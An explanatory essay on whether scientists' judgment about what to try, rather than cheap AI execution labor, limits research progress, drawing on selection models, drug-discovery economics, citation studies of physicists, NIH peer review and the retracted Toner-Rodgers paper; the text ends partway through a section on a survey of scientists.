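# Research taste as the scarce input in science: whether good judgment about what to try limits what cheap AI labor can discover

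## What research taste is and why it might be scarce

Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and deciding what their results mean. People mean taste when they say a good supervisor has something an equally clever first-year student lacks. The rest of research is execution, which means writing code, running experiments, and collecting and analyzing data. Researchers have long talked about taste informally, but it now bears on the question of how much science AI can produce, because AI systems do a great deal of execution, fast and in many copies at once.

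If execution were all that held science back, cheap AI labor would speed it up enormously. Many people who do research for a living doubt this. Their objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Execution is becoming cheap. AI systems do it quickly, and anyone can run as many copies as they can pay for.
2. Most things a researcher could try would fail, and many of those that would work don't matter.
3. A trial, meaning one executed test of an idea, still costs computing time, laboratory time or money, however cheap the labor behind it.
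4. So the number of trials stays limited, and progress depends on who chooses them well.
5. Copies of an AI system that choose badly waste their trials, and adding more such copies mostly adds waste.

Execution is clearly getting cheap. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two case studies in which AI agents were given the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

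Protein design shows how hopeless undirected trial and error can be. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, so a chain of 300 has 20^300 possible sequences, or about 10^390. Iyer points out in *Does AI speed up research?* that until recently the only reliable way to learn what shape a sequence would fold into was to make it in a laboratory and examine it, which took months per sequence. No amount of cheap labor could search that many sequences, so somebody has to make good guesses about which ones to try.

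The claim that trials keep their price is easy to check in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the cost of having human experts and AI systems design experiments under the same conditions. A run led by a human cost $9,123 on average, including salary, while a run led by the best model cost $282. Either could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, at $2.50 an hour, or $100 for a full run. That $100 is about 1% of the cost of the human-led run and over a third of the cost of the model-led run, and it would be the only cost left if labor were free.

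In some fields, though, this premise no longer holds, because a good enough predictor lets computation replace most of the expensive guessing. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 learned to predict protein shapes well enough that biologists now use its predictions to decide which laboratory experiments are worth running. Fifty years of laboratory work had determined about 170,000 structures, while Iyer puts the number of predicted ones at over 200 million.

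According to *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), scientists have to decide which untested ideas deserve scarce attention before any experiment or proof exists. As AI systems produce hypotheses and manuscripts in bulk, choosing which plausible ideas to work on becomes the slow step. *Atria Dawn* (2026) adds that agents with the same assumptions may have the same blind spots, so adding agents may increase the number of attempts without widening the search.

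### One turn of the research cycle

Suppose a team that trains language models wonders whether deleting near-duplicate documents from the training text would give a better model. One turn of the cycle goes like this:

- Pick a question (taste). The team could have worked on the model's architecture or on fifty other things. It bets that duplicates matter.
- Design a test (taste). The obvious plan is to train two small models that differ only in the deletion. But how small can they be before the result stops carrying over to large ones? And deletion shrinks the training text, so a careless comparison would mix up the effect of fewer duplicates with the effect of less data.
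- Carry it out (execution). Someone writes the filter, launches the training runs, restarts the one that crashed and collects the scores.
- Interpret the result (taste). The model with the cleaned text scores half a point higher. That may be a real effect. It may also be luck, because two runs that differ only in their random starting point can easily end half a point apart.
- Continue or stop (taste). The team can repeat the runs, move to a larger model or drop the idea.

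Execution would take up most of the working hours in such a project, and an AI agent can take over nearly all of them. The last step is harder to hand over because, as *Atria Dawn* observes, a finished experiment doesn't show whether to refine the approach, revisit an assumption or try something else entirely.

Execution requires some taste whenever the instructions are vague, as they usually are. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists jobs that an AI assistant could usefully do without being a researcher, including turning instructions into code, fixing minor faults, and working out what the user meant. But an agent told to "remove near-duplicates" has to decide how similar two documents must be, and that choice might determine the result.

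### The parts of taste

Jaffe and Sherburn divide AI research into implementation and research taste, and divide taste into three decisions: which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running, and what to conclude from the results. They cite a 2026 work by Huang for this account of taste, and they designed their own test to separate taste from coding ability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) finds that current evaluations mostly cover software engineering tasks, so they mostly measure implementation, the input that is getting cheap. Tests that run a project from start to finish do involve judgment, but they mix it with implementation. A poor score might come from a bad idea or a bug, and a good score might come from excellent engineering of a dull idea.

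Problem choice is the part of taste that decides which question to work on. Experimental taste covers the other two decisions, how to design experiments and what to learn from them, once the problem is fixed. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, in which strategic taste picks the mountain and tactical taste finds the way up. It classes noticing that an odd result deserves its own investigation as strategic, though this skill could fit either category, since it is used while interpreting an experiment but can change what the whole project is about. So a test with a fixed problem will miss some of what good researchers do even while they are running experiments.

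Choosing a problem may be different in kind from other research tasks. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that it requires weighing theoretical significance, tractability, the needs of a research community and the available resources, in ways that resist formal specification. The paper's running example is the search for solid electrolytes, a component of a new type of battery. AI tools can help with that search, but battery scientists first need to judge what is holding the technology back and whether a laboratory is available to check the candidates. If the obstacle lies elsewhere, even an excellent search for new materials achieves little. The paper objects that people using AI in science tend to start with a tool and look for problems that fit it.

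The advice to choose problems well is much older than AI. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave a well-known talk about it in 1986. He used to ask colleagues what the most important problem in their field was and what they were working on, which was awkward when the answers differed. He said that most great scientists keep some 10 to 20 important problems in mind and look for a way to attack one of them. On that view, a researcher needs both an important problem and a way to attack it. Hamming wanted people to make good use of their own working lives, while the AI version of the argument is about making good use of the supply of trials.

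To explain why good judgment might be rare, Iyer and *TastyBench* both draw on Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Nanda uses "taste" to mean all the intuition and judgment behind a project's open-ended decisions, where there is no obvious way to find the right answer. It includes a quick gut sense that an idea is promising or that an explanation is too neat. It also includes a slower conceptual framework, the deep knowledge of a field that lets a researcher say why the gut feeling is right, or overrule it. Nanda adds a sense of what the field needs and enough conviction to get through setbacks.

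Nanda thinks taste is a skill people learn much as a neural network does, from many examples with feedback, rather than something mystical or mainly inborn. But researchers get few examples. They can find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months to find out whether a research idea was good, and years for a whole research direction. Someone who gets a clear verdict on one major choice every six months will get only twenty in a decade. A mentor helps a lot, since a student can get an experienced opinion on several ideas in an afternoon. Papers help less than one might hope, because they mostly leave out the ideas that failed. *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* cites a similar complaint from Richard Feynman's 1965 Nobel lecture, that polished papers conceal the blind alleys.

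If Nanda is right, problem choice should be scarcer than experimental taste because its feedback is slower, and AI systems might find it harder to learn for the same reason. Iyer makes this argument, pointing out that developers can train a model on coding tasks by letting it try and checking the result, but nobody can rerun the history of technology to see which questions would have proved fruitful. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) agrees that taste is scarce and depends on sustained research experience, but argues that models can learn it from the research community's feedback on past work. This argument relies on David Hume's idea that a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Agreement among judges is a reasonable guide to which trials will succeed, but judges can be wrong, and a model that learns to match their opinions could learn their mistakes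 too.

### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a step that limits the pace of the whole, however fast the other steps become. Take a project that lasts ten weeks, five of them execution and five spent deciding what to do and what the results mean. An AI system that does the execution instantly cuts the project to five weeks. The whole goes only twice as fast, and no further improvement in execution will help. More generally, if execution takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

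1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If *p* is one half, making execution ten times faster gives a speedup of about 1.8, and making it instant gives 2. If *p* is nine tenths, the maximum speedup is 10. The possible speedup therefore depends heavily on how researchers spend their time.

Iyer applies this reasoning to empirical research in general, considering five stages: research taste, data analysis, experimentation, writing and publication. In Iyer's assessment, AI contributes least to taste, so taste is the binding constraint on the other stages.

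Scarce judgment can also limit how many projects run at once. *SciΠvot* (2026) is about agents meant to work around the clock on many projects in parallel, and it notes that frequent human intervention limits how many of them one scientist can supervise. If every project needs an hour of a scientist's attention each day, one scientist can keep about eight going. Adding a thousand agents wouldn't change that number, but agents that needed help half as often would double it.

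The ceiling of two in the ten-week example depends on the team working the same way after execution becomes much faster. If the team instead runs five decent experiments rather than agonizing over the one best experiment, labor partly replaces taste and the ceiling no longer applies. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* makes the related point that an AI company can gain a great deal from faster execution even if its agents invent nothing new in machine learning, because its researchers get results sooner. Faster results should also improve the researchers' taste, if Nanda is right about where taste comes from. Computing time limits these gains, since five decent experiments use more of it than one good one.

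The objection is serious, but its force depends on three questions that the premises leave open. The first is how much better the best researchers are at choosing what to try. If their ideas work out twice as often as everyone else's, cheap labor can make up the difference by trying twice as many, but it probably can't make up a hundredfold difference. Some forecasts of AI progress, including the AI Futures Model, depend heavily on this number. The second question is whether more labor can replace taste at all, which depends on how many resources each trial takes and whether extra copies of an AI system try different things or repeat the same ones. The third is whether AI systems lack taste in the first place. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the best model matched the experts' results with less than half the computing time, but somebody else had chosen the problems for it.

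## How choosing well multiplies a limited number of trials

Whether cheap labor can replace taste depends largely on what share of its candidate ideas a laboratory can afford to test. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate ideas, 20 of which (2%) would prove useful, and money for 50 trials. Assume for now that a trial always shows correctly whether an idea is useful.

- If the laboratory picks at random, it should find 1 useful idea.
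- If it has a judge who raises the hit rate (the share of trials that yield something useful) to 10%, it finds 5.
- If it hires ten times as many workers but still picks at random, it finishes the same 50 trials sooner and still finds 1.
- If it gets enough money to run all 1,000 trials, it finds all 20 and needs no judgment at all.

The number of finds is the number of trials times the hit rate, so this judge increases finds as much as a fivefold increase in the budget would. The extra workers save time but find nothing more.

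The judge's advantage has a ceiling, though. With only 20 useful ideas on the list, nobody can keep up a 10% hit rate for more than 200 trials. Even a perfect judge gains less and less over random choice as the budget grows:

| Trials the laboratory can afford | Useful ideas found at random | Found by a perfect judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 50 times |
| 50 | 1 | 20 | 20 times |
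| 200 | 4 | 20 | 5 times |
| 500 | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | none |

The advantage here can't exceed a factor of 50, because one idea in 50 is useful. If one in a million were useful, it could reach a factor of a million. Taste therefore helps most when useful ideas are rare and trials are few relative to ideas, and it makes no difference when there are enough trials to test every idea.

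The judge's value also depends on whether the laboratory wants many useful ideas or just one. Fifty random trials already have about a 64% chance of finding at least one. Choosing trials with the judge raises that to over 99%, but the bigger benefit is that the first success should come after about 10 trials rather than nearly 50.

Drug researchers already think in these terms when they use virtual screening, in which software scores molecules before laboratory testing. *Beyond the Score* (2026) defines the experimental budget as the number of compounds that can be tested in the laboratory, and argues that a screening method should help chemists pick a small set likely to contain compounds that work. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes an AI system with a similar problem, since generating hypotheses takes far fewer resources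 than testing them. Testing every hypothesis would waste resources on implausible or redundant ones, so the system starts from a varied set and refines each member. Redundancy is a separate problem from a low hit rate. The 1,000 ideas in the example are all different, but many copies of one AI system might keep proposing the same few.

### More proposals or a better judge

Cheap labor can also write more proposals for a judge to choose from. For a second illustration, suppose the values of ideas follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge scores *N* proposals, and the scores correlate with the true values by *r*, where 0 means that the scores are pure noise and 1 means that they are perfect. The laboratory then runs only the proposal with the highest score. Its expected value is

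*r* × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from the bell curve. The formula holds because, if scores and values are jointly normal, an idea that scores *s* standard deviations above average is worth *r* × *s* on average. The maximum *m*(*N*) is about 2.5 for 100 draws and about 3.9 for 10,000.

A weak judge (*r* = 0.2) choosing from 100 proposals gets an expected value of 0.5. Increasing the number of proposals to 10,000 raises that only to 0.8, while a better judge (*r* = 0.6) choosing from the original 100 gets 1.5. The weak judge would need roughly 20 trillion proposals to match that, because each further step up the bell curve is much rarer than the last.

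Extra proposals help a good judge more than a weak one. At *r* = 0.6, going from 100 proposals to 10,000 raises the result from 1.5 to 2.3, three times the weak judge's gain from the same increase. At *r* = 0, the increase yields no gain. Abundant proposals therefore most help people or AI systems that already have taste.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used nearly the same set-up to explain why drug development became less efficient even as its tools improved enormously. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Yet during the 1980s and 1990s, new methods raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. In their model, drug developers select candidates using laboratory or animal tests whose results correlate imperfectly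 with how the drug will do in people. For much of the range they considered, raising that correlation by 0.1 improved the choices more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was low, screening more candidates helped very little.

They also tried putting several tests in a row. To find one real success, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates, while three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 needed 70. To explain the puzzle, they suggest that the best disease models led to good treatments and then fell out of use, which left researchers with worse ones. This hypothesis would be hard to confirm because drug developers never directly measure most of the correlations involved. But the arithmetic shows that a decline in correlation too small for anyone to notice could cancel out a huge gain in throughput.

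There is also evidence that more candidates help when the method of judging them stays the same. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (2026) compares two searches for molecules that act on a receptor in the body, one covering 7 million molecules and the other 2.6 billion. Both used docking, in which software estimates how well a molecule fits its target. The larger search found more potent molecules, and only molecules from that search had a measurable effect on the receptor's activity. The researchers tested just 34 molecules from the smaller search, so this comparison is weak on its own, but *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites several others that also favor larger searches. Under the bell-curve formula, a pool about 370 times larger raises the expected top score by only a fifth, from about 5.2 standard deviations to 6.2, but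 that gain can still matter if a molecule is useless below some threshold.

### When a few ideas are worth far more than the rest

The value of research ideas may be heavy-tailed rather than bell-shaped, with a few ideas worth vastly more than the rest. Suppose that one of the 20 useful ideas in the first example is worth 100 and the other 19 are worth 1 each. The judge with the 10% hit rate still finds five useful ideas, but misses the most valuable one three times out of four, and averages about 30 in total value. A colleague who always recognizes the most valuable idea and picks the other 49 at random averages about 101. The colleague's hit rate is only about 4%, so hit rate can be a poor measure of taste when values are heavy-tailed.

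Heavy tails also make quantity more valuable. If the chance of an idea exceeding some value is inversely proportional to the square of that value, a hundredfold increase in the number of ideas raises the expected value of the best one tenfold. Under the bell curve, the same increase raised it from 2.5 to 3.9. That could be a strong argument for mass-producing proposals, if somebody can recognize the best one.

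Whether choosing more selectively keeps turning up better ideas depends on the judge's errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models a score as the true value plus an independent error. If large errors are rare enough, as they are with a bell curve, greater selectivity keeps helping. But if the errors have a much heavier tail than the values, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, and in the limit the top-scoring idea is no better on average than one picked at random. Such a judge might assess nearly every idea sensibly but occasionally rate a fatally flawed one far too highly. Someone who reads a hundred proposals may never make such an error, but a system that scores a billion will make it repeatedly.

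Choosing more selectively can even do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that if errors in the scores follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, scores and true values become negatively correlated among the top candidates. They estimate that in such cases, a judge whose scores have an overall correlation of 0.9 with true value should select no fewer than about the top half of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. If the errors are instead normally distributed, the correlation among top candidates weakens only very slowly as selection gets stricter.

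These results mostly assume that a judge's errors are independent of an idea's quality, which is doubtful. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* itself notes that more ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are harder to evaluate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that such dependence can ruin selection even without heavy tails. In its example, values follow a bell curve, and the judge rates very good and very bad ideas perfectly but makes large, unbiased errors about those within one standard deviation of average. The ideas with extremely high scores are then almost all ordinary ones that the judge has overrated.

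### Why the winner disappoints

Even an unbiased judge should expect the chosen idea to do worse than its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens whenever people take uncertain estimates at face value and pick the highest. The top-ranked idea is usually overrated, because overestimating an idea raises its rank just as real quality does.

The problem gets worse with more options. Suppose every option has the same true value and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the highest of three estimates is then too high by about 0.85 on average, and the highest of 30 by about 2. In the second example above, the weak judge's favorite among 10,000 proposals scores 3.9 and is worth 0.8. A laboratory that believed the score would expect nearly five times what it gets. It would still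 have made a good choice, since the average proposal is worth 0.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand about ideas of that kind, which pulls high estimates down. In the second example, this means multiplying the score by *r*. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction changes the expectations but not the ranking. If some are much noisier than others, it can change the choice. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label gives a reliable estimate of 50. The other nine estimates are very noisy, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes all hold 45 coins, so anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets fewer coins than someone who takes the box marked 50.

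Other readers object that the correction needs a starting estimate, and it isn't obvious where to get one. In research, the estimate would have to come from how often similar ideas have worked, which experienced researchers may know and newcomers mostly don't. So part of good taste may be knowing how much to discount one's own excitement about an idea.

### AI as prioritized search

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) presents an economic model of this kind of choice in research. A predictor, which may be a person or an AI system, gives every possible design a probability of success. Every test costs the same, and the first success wins a fixed prize. The best strategy is to test the designs in order, from most to least likely to succeed, and stop at the first success or when the next design's probability of success, multiplied by the prize,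 is less than the cost of testing it.

If the first *k* designs are worth testing and have probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, the chance of finding something is

1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₖ)

In an invented example, there are five designs to choose from, and each test costs 5% of the prize. A mediocre predictor gives the designs success probabilities of 20%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 3%, so the first four are worth testing. The search succeeds 42% of the time, takes 3.1 tests on average and makes an expected profit of 27% of the prize. A sharper predictor gives the same designs probabilities of 35%, 15%, 2%, 1% and 1%. Only the first two are worth testing, but the search succeeds 45% of the time, takes 1.65 tests on average and makes an expected profit of about 37% of the prize.

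Better prediction can also lead to more testing. If a predictor can't distinguish between designs and gives them all a 3% chance of success, none is worth testing at this price. If a better predictor gives a few of them more than 5%, those become worth testing. In the model, then, taste can determine whether a line of research is worth starting.

Under the model, a laboratory should favor long shots when prizes differ. Suppose one idea has a 10% chance of being worth 10, another has a 50% chance of being worth 2, and the laboratory keeps only the best result. Both ideas are worth 1 on average. The laboratory should test the long shot first, because if it succeeds there's no need to test the other. If the safer idea is tested first and succeeds, the long shot is still worth trying as long as a test costs less than 0.8. A judge who ranked ideas only by their chance of success would wrongly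 test the safer one first.

Testing designs one at a time saves money because the search can stop at a success, but it takes longer than testing many at once. Researchers therefore have more reason to test in parallel when tests are slow. Parallel testing makes choosing harder, because the judge must pick the whole batch before seeing any results. Agrawal and colleagues also consider tests that researchers run to improve the predictor, even though the design will probably fail.

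In their model, Agrawal and colleagues treat better prediction and more testing capacity as complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. The same is true in the first example, where an extra trial finds an average of 0.02 useful ideas when the laboratory picks at random and 0.1 when it has the good judge. A laboratory whose AI systems develop better taste should therefore want to spend more on trials, and may gain little from the improvement if it can't.

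The model covers only part of research taste. It takes the set of possible designs as given, which means someone has already chosen the problem, and it assumes that a test never mistakes a failure for a success. *AI in Science* (2026), a later work by the same economists, adds some of what is missing. It divides research into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing) and multiplies their productivities. A tenfold gain at one stage therefore raises the total tenfold, but very low productivity at any stage greatly lowers the total. The economists expect human judgment to remain necessary where data are sparse, but they adopt this as a working assumption for roughly the next ten years rather than deriving it from the model.

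### Cheap and expensive trials

How much all this matters varies between fields, because trials differ in price and in how clearly they settle a question.

Computer-checked proofs are among the easiest ideas to test. A program can verify every step of a formal proof with very little computation, so a failed attempt wastes only the computing time that went into it. An AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep whatever passes, much like the laboratory that could test all 1,000 ideas. Judgment is still needed to guide the search, because there are far too many possible proofs to try them all. It is also needed to decide which theorems are worth proving, since the checker only tests whether a proof is valid.

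A small training run of an AI model costs more and gives a less conclusive result. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) note in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that testing an idea in AI research takes substantial labor and computing power. If the labor were free and each trial used the $100 of computing time allowed in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, trying every idea in the first example would cost $100,000.

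But small training runs give noisy results. Suppose that 5% of useless ideas look useful when tested, and that useful ones always pass. Testing all 1,000 ideas would then produce 20 real successes and 49 false ones, so fewer than a third of the apparent successes would be real. The judge with the 10% hit rate would get 5 real successes and about 2 false ones from 50 trials. Even when every idea can be tried, then, taste helps researchers avoid false leads. Repeating the promising runs would eliminate most of the false successes, but confirming a result in a large model takes far more compute.

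The same problem is worse in large drug screens. *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery* points out that a scoring method that wrongly passes one molecule in a million would produce 10,000 false hits from a library of 10 billion. Someone then has to choose which hits to test in the laboratory.

Clinical trials are among the most expensive experiments. Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that designing a single drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average. Scannell and Bosley note that failures account for most of the cost of drug development. A company with a thousand candidate drugs might be able to afford trials of only ten. With the odds in the first example, a perfect judge would find fifty times as many useful drugs as random choice. Cheap AI labor could help the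 company prepare its candidates, but the company would still have to choose which ten to test.

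## Evidence from human science on how rare good judgment is

It is hard to measure how much scientists differ in their ability to pick useful ideas, because someone with many successes may have chosen well, tried more things than other people or been lucky.

### Trying more or choosing better

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who studies creative careers, puts much of the difference down to quantity. Simonton's equal-odds rule holds that hits, meaning successful works, rise in proportion to total output. A scientist who publishes *T* papers should have

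*ρT* + *u*

hits, where *ρ* is the average share of papers that succeed and *u* is a random error unrelated to *T*. Someone who writes twice as many papers should have about twice as many hits, and about twice as many flops. The observation is old. Young (2023) credits it to the Belgian sociologist Adolphe Quetelet, who noticed the link between productivity and creative success nearly two centuries ago. Simonton also found that the share of hits stays roughly level throughout a career, so people tend to produce their most forgettable work in the same years as their best.

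Luck alone can make some scientists look talented. Suppose 1,000 scientists publish 100 papers each, and every paper has a 5% chance of being a hit. The scientists will average five hits each, but about 28 of them will have ten or more, and about six will have none. Although only luck separates those 28 from the rest, they would probably give convincing accounts of how they choose their problems if interviewed.

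Some scientists could have better taste than others even if the equal-odds rule holds. The rule implies that prolific scientists have the same hit rate as others on average, but individual hit rates can still differ, as long as the differences are unrelated to how much people publish. To check for such differences, *Strict Equal Odds* derives how widely hit counts should scatter if everyone had the same hit rate, then compares that with the scatter in real data. In the example above, the standard deviation should be about 2.2 hits with equal hit rates. A much wider scatter would mean that some people have higher hit rates than others.

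Published papers are also a poor measure of how many ideas scientists try. A scientist who drops a bad idea after a week never publishes it, so a hit rate per paper leaves out the judgment behind that decision.

### A stable personal factor

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had been publishing for at least 20 years. Each physicist's most-cited paper, counting citations ten years after publication, was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale forced him to retire.

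This finding seems to conflict with Nanda's view that researchers learn taste from years of feedback, because their papers should then improve with experience. Perhaps most of the learning happens early, or experienced scientists take on harder problems, or citations don't reflect the improvement.

The team first tried a model with only quantity and luck, in which every paper by every physicist draws its impact from the same distribution. It failed, partly because it couldn't explain why the most successful papers came from physicists whose other papers also did well. So they added a personal factor:

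impact = *Q* × *p*

Here *Q* is fixed for each scientist, and *p* is a random term with the same distribution for everyone. A scientist's *Q* is estimated as the geometric mean of their papers' citation counts divided by about 2.5, which is the geometric mean of *p* in the data (the average natural logarithm of *p* is 0.92). A physicist whose papers have a geometric mean of 25 citations has a *Q* of about 10, and one with a geometric mean of 3 has a *Q* of about 1.2.

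Because *Q* is an average, writing more papers makes the estimate more reliable without raising it. Even if one of a physicist's 50 papers had received 1,000 citations instead of 10, *Q* would be only about 10% higher. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had very different *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

*Q* also stays fairly stable over a career. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the values from the first and second halves of their careers differed by no more than chance would predict. Sinatra and colleagues found that *Q* identified Nobel laureates better than total citations did, and that the number of papers was the worst predictor they tried. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted the same model to other creative careers and found results consistent with those for scientists.

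How rare is a high *Q*? The estimated variance of its logarithm is 0.21, against 0.93 for luck, so *Q* accounts for only about 18% of the variation between papers. A physicist at the 95th percentile has a *Q* about 2.1 times the median. That sounds modest, but the gap widens for rarer successes. The fitted distributions imply the following:

| Citations after ten years | Share of papers, median *Q* | Share of papers, 95th-percentile *Q* | Ratio |
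|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 5% | 20% | about 4 |
| 100 or more | 0.2% | 1.9% | about 9 |
| 200 or more | 0.02% | 0.26% | about 15 |

Whether extra labor can make up for a lower *Q* therefore depends on what counts as success. The median physicist could match the higher-*Q* physicist's total citations by writing about twice as many papers, but would need about 15 times as many to match the number of papers with 200 citations. The last row relies on the extreme tail of a fitted curve, so its exact ratio is uncertain, but the gap will grow with the citation threshold in any model of this shape. For comparison, the AI Futures Model uses a survey-based figure of 3.7 for its gap in taste.

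### What goes into Q

*Q* measures a lot more than taste. The data contain only the product of *Q* and *p*, so anything that persists from paper to paper ends up in *Q*, the personal factor. If a physicist reliably chose projects with twice the usual potential, that advantage would raise their estimated *Q*, even though the model assumes that scientists pick projects at random and then improve on them.

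The same goes for advantages that have nothing to do with judgment. Technical skill persists, as do a well-equipped laboratory and a famous name that makes people more likely to read and cite a paper. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how *Q* depends on education, institution, gender or publishing habits, and that the mathematics would be the same whatever *Q* reflects. But they found that *Q* changed little when they left out individual collaborators.

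Differences in scientists' success may not reflect any difference in talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) starts from a model in which scientists cite a few random papers and copy some of those papers' references, so papers gather citations partly because they already have some. The simplest version does not match the physicists' records, but the paper argues that an upgraded version could reproduce them without any differences in ability.

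*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) models how impact changes within a career and finds periods of unusually good work, whereas the *Q* model was built to explain differences between people. If a scientist can have a few unusually good years, some of what looks like permanent good judgment may come from having found a rich problem.

I expect taste explains only part of the twofold gap at the 95th percentile. But the sample includes only people who stayed in physics for at least 20 years. The gap would probably be wider if the sample included those who left earlier, some of whom may have left because their projects kept failing.

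### Whether reviewers can pick winners

A more direct test of judgment is to have experts score projects before anyone carries them out, then compare the scores with the results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, routinely has panels of scientists score grant applications and uses the scores to decide which ones to fund.

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. To test whether reviewers were simply rewarding famous applicants, Li and Agha controlled for applicants' earlier publications and grants, institutions and career stage, and the relationship held. They take this to mean that reviewers can see something in a proposal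 that the applicant's record doesn't show.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They looked only at the 102,740 funded grants that had scored in the top fifth, and found that scores within that group were poor at distinguishing productive grants from unproductive ones. They considered this the relevant group because the NIH often funds only about a tenth of applications, so its hard decisions are all about strong candidates.

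I think both readings are mostly right. A 15% difference in average citations is easy to detect across 130,000 grants, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two of them. If results vary between grants about as much as citations vary between physics papers, and two grants are one standard deviation apart in score, the one with the better score would do better only about 54% of the time.

Looking only at top-scoring grants also makes reviewers seem worse than they are. If scores correlated at 0.4 with later results across all applications, and both followed a bell curve, the correlation within the top fifth would be about 0.2. Reviewers may be good at rejecting hopeless proposals, but these data can't show it, since nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved with funding.

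Experts seem to judge research in advance better than chance, but only roughly. Reviewers also disagree with each other, including about AI safety proposals. The NIH panels did poorly at ranking strong proposals, which is the kind of ranking a laboratory with a long list of plausible ideas would need to do.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

For a few months, there seemed to be direct evidence that judgment decides who gains from AI. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper describing a US company that had given its more than 1,000 researchers an AI tool for proposing new materials. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and generated 17% more product innovations.

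The paper's most important claim about research taste was that the best scientists nearly doubled their output with the tool, while the bottom third gained little. According to the paper, the tool took over much of the work of generating ideas, so scientists spent more of their effort judging its suggestions. The best scientists could tell which suggestions were promising, while others wasted resources testing false leads. This is almost exactly what one would expect if good judgment limits what cheap AI labor can discover, and the paper circulated widely. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a March 2025 Congressional Research Service report among its documents on the case.

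MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025 in *Assuring an accurate research record*. After a confidential review, the university said it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, said nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion. MIT did not disclose the outcome of the review, citing privacy law and its own policy, but said the author was no longer at the university.

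The paper should no longer count as evidence for or against its conclusion, which may still be true. The model by Agrawal and colleagues gives a reason to expect it, since better prediction and more testing make each other more valuable. But that argument is theoretical, and the NIH studies measured reviewers' judgment without AI.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring research directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied their own question or idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of its answers, and did so more often when the task required greater expertise. So scientists still choose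 much of what to study, but the records don't show whether those who choose well get more out of AI than those who choose badly. Finding that out would take a real version of the study that Toner-Rodgers described.

### A growing queue of untested ideas

For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK on behalf of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The headline saving of nearly seven hours a week is the average among scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that these scientists made up about three quarters of the sample, so the average over everyone would be nearer five hours if the rest saved nothing.

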